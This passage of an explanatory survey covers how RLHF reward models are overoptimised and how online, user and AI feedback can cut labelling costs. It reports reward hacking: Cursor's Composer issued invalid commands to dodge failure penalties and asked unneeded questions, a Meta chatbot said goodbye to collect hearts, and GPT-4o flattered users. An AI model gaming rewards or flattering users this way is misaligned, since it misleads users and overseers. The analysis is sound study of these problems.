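In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but it didn't change the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

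The penalty requires no extra labels, but *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that it leaves the policy less room to improve. Developers also have to decide how far to let the policy move. They need another measure of quality for this, such as people judging samples during training, because the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to ln M, where M is the number of labels. Going from 1,000 labels to a million would then double the KL divergence, so the policy could move about 1.4 times as far, with distance measured as the square root of the KL divergence.

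### Averaging several reward models

Reward models that make different mistakes won't necessarily all overrate the same response, so an ensemble can reduce overoptimisation by averaging their scores or, more cautiously, by using the lowest one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced this method for language models, partly because larger reward models aren't always available.

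The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. For J models with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the effective number of independent models as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share errors, especially about behaviour that the labels don't cover.

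Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such shared errors from the models' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. An ensemble needs no extra labels, but running every member on every response takes more time and memory.

### New labels on new behaviour

People can correct a reward model by judging what the policy does now. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels and a new reward model each time, each round should bring a gain of (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Over all k rounds, this adds up to

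d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The new labels therefore add βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.4 to 3.2, and another four would add only 0.9. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a larger simulated teacher. In each of four rounds, the teacher compared responses to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds that each restarted from the original policy, the score stayed positive even at such divergences. Some overoptimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

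Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on the newest 1,000 labels alone, and these avoided the collapse too. Since the first reward model also had 1,000 labels, this is good evidence that it matters which behaviour the labels cover, not just how many there are. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still, so old labels remained useful. The study didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much the rounds add for the same human effort.

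Restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable, but it throws away the previous round's progress. Policies that carried on from the previous round did worst. After overoptimising again in the second round, they never recovered, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. Averaging each policy's weights with its weights from the start of the round helped, but didn't rescue the worst runs. Ensembling the reward models from all rounds helped little when each model had 70 million parameters, but nearly matched pooling the labels when each had 160 million.

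People would need between 11 and 333 hours to answer four rounds of 1,000 comparisons, based on the 10 seconds to 5 minutes per answer reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. This excludes the time spent on training between rounds.

Adding examples of known faults to a reward model's training data may not be enough to stop a policy from exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the 30,000 examples used to train their reward model for counselling. Each new pair matched a good reply with one that had a fault seen in the earlier run. The new reward model predicted psychologists' preferences about as well as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the benchmark score again rose and then fell. This time, the policy's replies mostly had different faults. The added pairs came from an automatic procedure and an earlier policy, so people might still have been able to correct the new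 faults as they appeared.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a language model looked for suspicious patterns among the highly rewarded responses and wrote a penalty for them. With these penalties, the counselling score ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37. It peaked at 3.92, which the unpenalised policy never reached, so stopping that policy early would not have matched that peak. The method takes no human time during training, but another language model has to check every response, and a penalty can't be applied until the fault has spread to several responses.

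If someone can write a roughly correct reward, people may only need to correct its errors. For example, a reward for high average speed can lead automated cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a teacher compares runs of the newly trained policy with runs of an acceptable reference policy. If the teacher prefers the reference run but the written reward ranks it lower, the algorithm mainly lowers the reward for what the new policy did. Where the teacher agrees with the written reward, the algorithm changes the reward as little as possible. In simulated control tasks, this took substantially fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch, but a program supplied the labels, and somebody first had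 to provide the written reward and the reference policy.

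## Online feedback for language models: the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment

Wolf and colleagues collected new labels in four rounds, while Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used hundreds. In the DeepMind experiment, a program made all the choices in place of people, and the team updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. In March 2026 they reported that a model trained this way on fewer than 20,000 choices did as well as one trained offline on 200,000.

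### The model, the prompts and the simulated rater

The language model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The researchers took 202,000 different prompts from an internal collection, on topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarising. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

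The simulated teacher uses a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the Gemma model, so the teacher's preferences are too complex for the learner to reproduce easily. Asghari and colleagues hope this makes their results more likely to hold for people, whose preferences are also complex.

The same teacher evaluates the trained model. The trained model and the starting model each answer the 1,000 evaluation prompts, and the teacher gives the probability that it would prefer the trained model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that hasn't changed scores 50%.

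### Four ways to collect the same labels

The experiment compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Which responses the teacher compares | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Two from the most recently trained model | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current model | Every batch of 64 choices |
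| Information-directed exploration | The two of those 16 whose comparison should teach the most | Every batch of 64 choices |

The periodic procedure trains a new reward model and a new policy from their initial weights each time, using all the labels so far. Shorter periods give better results but take more computation, because the models are retrained more often. The two online procedures avoid retraining from scratch by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

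The procedures differ in more than the timing of the labels. The offline procedure trains the policy using two random responses to each prompt, while the online ones also use the best and worst of 16. Asghari and colleagues developed each procedure by trial and error and compared the best version they had found of each. This comparison is sensible for choosing a procedure, but it can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the timing of the labels alone.

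### One round of 64 choices

In information-directed exploration, each round goes as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. There are 120 possible pairs of responses per prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the teacher's choice for each pair. The algorithm selects the pair for which the predicted probabilities have the highest variance.
3. The teacher picks the better response in each of the 64 selected pairs.
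4. The algorithm updates the reward model and then the ensemble with these choices.
5. It updates the language model using the pair the teacher judged and the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
6. The language model writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. The algorithm updates it again using the reward model's scores, without asking the teacher anything.

The second step uses the disagreement rule, which had mixed results in the robot and Atari experiments. A hundred separate reward models of this size would be impractical, so the members of the ensemble share one large backbone, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers. Each member feeds these numbers into two small networks and adds their outputs. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The random networks make the members disagree at first. Labels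 reduce the disagreement about responses like those the teacher has judged, but the members can still disagree about other responses. The small networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral". The reward model would learn almost nothing from a choice between the first two.

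Some of the same researchers had already used an ensemble of this kind to choose questions. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reached high performance with far fewer queries, but they updated only the reward model, not the language model.

The 2026 algorithm sends the teacher disputed pairs, which are useful for the reward model, and also trains the policy on pairs with a large gap in predicted quality. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' results with DPO.

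### Why online training collapses

With earlier online algorithms, the model improved for a while and then got much worse. The researchers could go back to a version saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but both gave worse results than a small change to the update rule.

The algorithm gives each response Y a reinforcement signal that depends on how it compares with the other response, Y′:

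signal = P(Y over Y′) − 0.5 + ε

P is the reward model's prediction, and ε is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". As in COACH, a positive signal makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If P is 70% for the better response, the two signals are 0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so the algorithm encourages the better response more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

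The nudge prevented the collapse in the experiment, but the paper doesn't explain why. Ordinary overoptimisation probably didn't cause the collapse, because the reward model receives labels on the policy's current behaviour in every round.

Other research suggests that the negative signals are the cause. When an update makes an unlikely word even less likely, most of the freed probability goes to words that were already likely, and the model's responses can become very uniform. *BAPO* (2025) reports that including more of the unlikely words with negative signals in the updates lowered performance and sped up this loss of variety. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also identifies negative examples as the main hazard when a model learns from responses that an earlier version wrote. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues stabilised training by multiplying negative rewards by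 a constant below 1, which likewise weakens discouragement relative to encouragement.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for a similar method. Adding a constant to every signal acts like supervised training on the sampled responses, so it pulls the policy towards the one that produced them. If the responses were sampled exactly from the current policy, this pull would be zero on average. But the DeepMind researchers sampled each token from only the five most probable ones, so the pull may have kept the policy from drifting towards strange, improbable text. They didn't test this explanation.

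The update also penalizes the policy for moving away from an "anchor", a running average of the policy's past weights. Because the anchor follows the policy, the policy can move a long way over the whole run, but only gradually. A penalty tied to the starting model would hold the policy back more and more as it improved.

### A tenfold saving

With information-directed exploration, the model reached the same win rate after 20,000 choices as the offline procedure did after more than 200,000. Asghari and colleagues credit both the continual updates and the choice of pairs with large gains. They plot the win rates but don't state in the text how much each of the two changes contributed.

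The reward model was also important. The best version tested that updated the language model directly from the teacher's choices did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online procedure with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model can score responses the teacher never sees, including all those in the sixth step.

The comparison with periodic training is less informative at 20,000 choices, because the periodic procedure first updates its models after 25,600 and is still collecting choices about the starting model's responses. By then the online procedures, which update after every batch of 64 choices, have updated their models about 313 times. Updating every ten batches, or 640 choices, would take only 31 rounds and might preserve much of the gain, but the experiment didn't test any update interval between 64 and 25,600 choices.

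The saving in labels requires more computing per label. Each round produces 2,048 responses for 64 labels, or 32 per label, so reaching 20,000 labels takes about 640,000 responses. The offline procedure needs two responses for each label and, if its policy training uses batches of the same size, another two for each prompt, which would total 800,000 for 200,000 labels. On that assumption, the online model needed about as much generated text as the offline model to reach the same win rate, though it also had to update its ensemble.

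### Extending the curves to a million labels

The abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, with one million online labels matching one billion offline ones. This is a projection. The researchers fitted the following curve to the results of each procedure and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each procedure. The curve reaches 50% when n equals a and then approaches 100%, more quickly for larger b. With b = 0.1, ten times as many labels reduce the gap to 100% by about a fifth.

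To find how many offline labels m match n online labels, we set the two curves equal:

(m/a_offline)^(b_offline) = (n/a_online)^(b_online)

So m is proportional to n^(b_online / b_offline). Between the measured point and the projected one, n grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, while m grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion, so b_online / b_offline must be about ln 5,000 / ln 50 = 2.18.

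The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the gain at 20,000 labels is exactly tenfold, other ratios give:

| b_online / b_offline | Projected gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.8 | 229 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,536 |

A small error in the predicted win rate also has a large effect on the estimated gain. The paper's text doesn't give the fitted values of a and b, so suppose that both procedures have a win rate of 75% at the measured point and that b_offline is 0.1. The curves then predict a win rate of 89.3% for both one million online labels and one billion offline labels. If the online model actually reached 87%, which is 2.3 percentage points lower, the offline procedure would need only 138 million labels to match it, and the gain would fall from 1,000-fold to 138-fold.

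There are good reasons to doubt that the curves keep their shape. The trained model can at best tie with the starting model on prompts the starting model already answers perfectly, such as requests for a one-word classification. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, its win rate couldn't exceed 95%, counting each tie as half a win. A model with 9 billion parameters may reach its own limit earlier.

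The offline curve could also flatten, because all its labels are for the starting model's responses. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling on what a model can learn from such labels rises very slowly. If offline training levelled off below the online win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match it, and the gain would have no finite value. So the projection could be wrong in either direction.

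A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run used, and nobody is likely to collect that many to test the offline half of the projection. The online half is easier to test because it extends to only five times the number of training prompts. For a developer with a budget of one million labels, the online model's actual win rate matters more than the number of offline labels needed to match it.

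### Waiting for 313 answers in a row

Human raters would add a delay to every round. At 64 choices per round, 20,000 choices take 313 rounds, and one million take 15,625. Each round uses the models from the previous one, so the delays add up:

| Human delay per round | Added time for 20,000 choices | Added time for one million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 hours | 11 days |
| 5 minutes | 26 hours | 54 days |
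| 1 hour | 13 days | 1.8 years |
| 1 day | 10 months | 43 years |

A developer could keep the delay short by having 64 raters ready to answer one question each per round, but the raters would have to wait while the models update. Suppose an answer takes one minute and the rest of the round takes five. The raters would spend 333 hours judging and about 1,670 hours waiting, or about 2,000 hours in total. Labelling 200,000 pairs offline would take 3,333 hours at the same pace. If the raters are paid while they wait, a tenfold reduction in labels reduces paid hours by only 40%.

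To get around this, raters could do other work between rounds, or the system could send out new questions before the previous answers are in, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their queue. The labels would then refer to a policy that is a few updates old, which may do little harm if each update is small. Larger batches would also reduce the number of rounds. The DeepMind experiment provides no data on these options because it varied neither the delay nor the batch size of the online procedures.

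Selected questions may also take people longer to answer. Another of the paper's examples uses a prompt about the reason for a 1933 government order on gold. The pair with the least variance is two nearly identical sentences, while the pair with the most is two longer answers that give the same reason but support it differently. A rater would have to check both explanations against the article.

The same teacher also grades the models, so picking up the teacher's mistakes from fewer labels raises a learner's win rate. Testing the final models with human raters would have checked for this with little human effort, since one thousand comparisons at five minutes each take about 83 hours.

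### Weekly updates with real people

Anthropic had tested repeated updates with human raters four years earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. The paper calls its procedure "iterated online" training, but the researchers trained new models about once a week, so the feedback was periodic.

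They collected comparisons about helpfulness in three stages:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 |
| The best of several responses (usually 16), chosen by a reward model | 52,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and replaced about weekly, over about five weeks | 22,000 |

A controlled test compared a policy trained on the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage with one trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Both policies used the same total number of labels and the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

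This is good evidence that labels on better responses help a learner more, since real people both gave the labels and judged the result. It is weaker evidence about the weekly updates, because a third of the second policy's labels were on selected responses from the initial model, and producing those doesn't require retraining a policy. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

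Crowdworkers who collect 22,000 comparisons in five weeks produce 4,400 a week, enough to fill one of the DeepMind experiment's batches of 64 about every two and a half hours. At that pace, they could supply 20,000 labels in a month if the models updated automatically after each batch. If the models updated only once a week, the 313 batches would take six years. Even without waiting for updates, one million labels would take more than four years at the same pace, so a developer would need many more raters.

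Anthropic's project also had problems that may not appear with a simulated teacher. During training, the crowdworkers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the first stage but 67% on those from the RLHF models, so better responses were harder to tell apart. RLHF also tends to make a model's responses less varied, which leaves less to compare. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by having several versions of the model answer at once.

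### Do more labels help at all?

Asghari and colleagues present their result as a response to Hou and colleagues, whom they cite for the finding that far more preference data brings hardly any improvement. However, Hou and colleagues found weak returns from training the policy on more prompts, which added no human labels. When they trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts against a fixed reward model, performance on most reasoning tasks rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's scores kept rising.

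Hou and colleagues found that reward models improved with more training data. They trained the models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and used them to pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to human preferences. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that RLHF performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

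So these studies are compatible with the DeepMind result, which relied on new labels for the policy's current responses.

Hou and colleagues also found that, with the same reward model, the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The DeepMind experiment used only a 9-billion-parameter policy, so its tenfold saving may not hold for the much larger models that developers release.

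### Smaller gains from exploration elsewhere

Two months after the DeepMind paper, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEPO, another method for exploring while labels arrive. DEPO builds on DPO. It represents each response by 512 numbers taken from a language model's internal activity, and tracks which kinds of differences between responses past comparisons have covered. It adds a bonus to the training objective that is larger for less familiar differences. In the simplest case, the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of similar comparisons, so it is a fifth as large after 100 of them as after 4.

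The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with a reward model as the simulated teacher. The table shows how often the teacher preferred the trained model's responses:

| Method | Narrow set of prompts, round 2 | Same, round 3 | General prompts, round 2 | Same, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 66.6% | 72.5% | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| POPO, an earlier exploration method | 68.2% | 73.2% | 89.1% | 92.4% |
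| DEPO | 68.9% | 74.1% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

If DEPO improves steadily between rounds, it reaches plain DPO's final score after about 2.7 rounds on the narrow prompts and 2.5 on the general ones. If the rounds are also equal in size, DEPO needs 10% to 16% fewer labels than plain DPO to reach that score, which is much less than a tenfold reduction.

The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. Plain DPO in this test also received labels on new responses in every round, while the DeepMind figure compares exploration with a model that never received such labels. The gap between DeepMind's two online procedures would be a fairer comparison. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration, which used a narrower range of prompts, at two to five times.

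DEPO also provides some evidence that the source of the responses matters. The final win rate on general prompts was 92.5% when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the original model. In a separate experiment on programming problems, the researchers replaced the teacher with automatic tests, and DEPO again did better than the other methods. No human raters took part in either experiment.

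An independent team would find it hard to repeat the DeepMind experiment. The prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details behind the repeated updates of Claude and Llama 2 weren't fully available either, and sets out a procedure that others can follow. No independent replication of the tenfold saving, with either simulated or human raters, seems to have appeared by October 2026.

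## Signals from users and labels from AI models

The DeepMind team avoided waiting for human raters by using a program instead, but a commercial product has to please real people. Its developers can get feedback quickly by recording what users already do, such as accepting a suggestion or pressing a thumbs-up button. They can also have another AI model compare the responses, and ask people only about the cases the model is likely to get wrong. Both kinds of feedback arrive much faster than paid raters' judgements, but they don't always measure what those judgements measure.

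### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor is a code editor with a model called Tab, which tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. If it is confident enough in a prediction, the editor displays it, and the programmer decides whether to accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on these decisions.

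Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15, so the model learns to show the first and hold back the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

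As in COACH, the algorithm multiplies this reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's action, without a reward model. The calculation is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, although a programmer may need only a second to accept or reject a suggestion.

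Each cycle therefore covers 25 to 33 million requests. Many of these produce no label because the editor shows nothing, but if even one request in 100 produced a label, users would supply 4 million labels a day. A paid rater working at 720 labels an hour would need more than 5,500 hours to produce that many.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and mainly gained fewer interruptions. For example, if they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't compare the new model with one trained offline on the same decisions, so it's unclear how much the frequent updates contributed.

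Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion also doesn't prove that it was useful, because the programmer may delete the code a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of "accepted and retained characters" by 20%.

### Coding agents and slower feedback

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and checks it for regressions before releasing it.

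The company measured the effect in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product at the same time. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These are modest gains for so much data, and the post gives no margins of error. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say progress requires large batches.

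Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

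Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users want their work done and won't tolerate them. But users' annoyance helps only if it affects the reward, and Cursor was discarding the sessions with invalid commands, so annoyance in those sessions had no effect. Its engineers discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

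Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer and arrive later, but each response would cover a finished piece of work and should be easier to interpret.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Chatbot users rarely rate what they read. Han, Chen and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to only about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages.

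The reward model was good at predicting which versions of the chatbot users would like. Across ten versions that hadn't been optimised for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts from real users:

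| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and the language model learned to end conversations. In one case, the version with the highest weight answered a user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' statement that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

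This is overoptimisation, but collecting more hearts wouldn't have solved it, because the hearts correctly recorded that users liked friendly endings. The mistake was treating them as a measure of how good a response was.

Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers used such signals only to help choose good responses for supervised training. They decided not to train on the signals directly because they found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, which led reward models to score long answers above questions. The reward models' scores also depended too much on the mood of the earlier conversation.

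They also tested whether recent user data was better than old data. They trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. In an A/B test, people who used the characters at all used the first copy 10.6% more than the second. The responses were new for both copies, so even the prompts become less useful as the product changes.

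### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

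OpenAI only partly blames these ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment suggests that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company says the user ratings likely amplified the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It published no test of the same update without the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

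OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and in A/B tests a small group of users seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers who had spent a long time with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-ups will favour a flattering model, just as the training did.

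ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI had plenty of labels. Cursor Tab's users can judge its suggestions better, because a programmer usually knows what they were about to type, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

Companies also can't train and supervise users as they can hired raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two different models. If one model is usually better, someone who clicks at random will still choose it only half the time, which makes careless users easier to identify. But this method can't filter out a preference for flattery that attentive users share. Learning from use also reduces users' privacy. GitHub's policy for Copilot lists code snippets, comments, and file names among the data the company may collect for training.

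### Asking a model to compare

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares responses in place of a person. Its prompt contains the task, the criteria, sometimes a few examples, and two responses marked A and B. The model gives a short reason and names the better response. As with human choices, developers can use the model's choices to train a reward model or to update a policy directly.

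Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) include their prompts in *RLTHF*. The prompt for comparing summaries of Reddit posts lists six qualities in rough order of importance, including accuracy, clarity and brevity. The model must choose one summary even if the two seem equally good.

AI labels can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which responses are shown. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI labellers agreed with people 63.03% of the time when the response people preferred came first, and 69.30% when it came second. Developers can ask each question twice, reversing the order the second time, and discard contradictory answers. This doubles the computation but takes no human time.

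### Sending people the doubtful cases

RLTHF (Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback) starts with AI labels and uses people to correct some of them. The difficulty is finding the wrong labels without checking them all. Xu and colleagues train a reward model on the AI labels and then look for labels it disagrees with. For each pair, they calculate

difference = predicted reward of the chosen response − predicted reward of the rejected one

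If the reward model gives the AI labeller's chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the label is probably right. If the chosen response scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.9, the difference is −0.6. The label then conflicts with patterns the reward model learned from the other labels, so it is more likely to be wrong.

The method then repeats these steps:

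1. It sorts all the pairs by this difference and estimates where the clearly correct labels begin.
2. It reverses labels that are equally far on the negative side without asking anyone. If the clearly correct labels begin at 3, for example, it reverses those below −3.
3. People label the next pairs up from that point.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each one repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable.

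The researchers tested this on 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's human-preference data and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They ran the method on a quarter of each dataset, using human labels for 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset. In total, the method used human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500).

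With GPT-4o as the AI labeller, accuracy on new chatbot pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and accuracy on summaries rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on each set of labels. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared its responses with those of the same model before DPO. The table shows how often the trained model won:

| Labels used for training | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
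|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone were nearly as good as human ones for summaries but useless for chatbot responses. RLTHF did better than using human labels for every pair, but only by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this lead to leaving out unreliable labels. With 4,000 test prompts, chance alone could produce a difference of about one point, even before counting variation between training runs.

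In a further test with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy on chatbot pairs was still about 75% after five rounds without human input, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Adding human labels without repeating them or filtering the AI labels left accuracy at about 76%. Spreading the human labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once, but many small rounds were not clearly better than a few larger ones. Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds, so that people don't have to wait through a long series of updates.

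### Labels that nobody gave

The RLTHF experiments collected no new human labels. When the method required a human label, the researchers took it from existing datasets, where they had already changed many of the labels. They had trained a reward model on all the original human choices and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. The resulting labels served as the correct answers in every experiment.

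Xu and colleagues made this change because the original data contains many mistakes, and Claude did judge the models trained on the changed labels to be better. But the change also makes the task easier, because a reward model had already removed the choices that such a model finds hard to predict. An accuracy of 89.6% therefore doesn't mean that the method predicts what people actually chose. By comparison, Bai and colleagues' reward model predicted 74% of people's choices in the first stage of Anthropic's data collection. The clean-up also used every human label in the dataset, and a developer who wants to collect only 6% of them won't have the rest.

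The experiment shows that the method is good at finding AI labels that conflict with a consistent standard, but not that labeling 6% of the pairs is enough with real people. At 10 seconds to 5 minutes per answer, 9,700 labels would take about 27 to 800 hours, compared with 450 to 13,400 for all 161,000 pairs. The true saving would probably be smaller, since people would get the doubtful pairs and might need longer for each.

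The method can also miss mistakes that the AI labeller makes consistently. If the labeller always prefers the longer response, the reward model will learn the same preference and agree with its labels. These pairs will look clearly correct, so people will rarely see them. As a safeguard, RLTHF has people check a small sample of the apparently correct labels, less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most 161 labels for the chatbot pairs. Such a sample would reveal a widespread problem, but a fault that affects 1% of the pairs would turn up only once or twice.

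### Where people and AI labellers disagree

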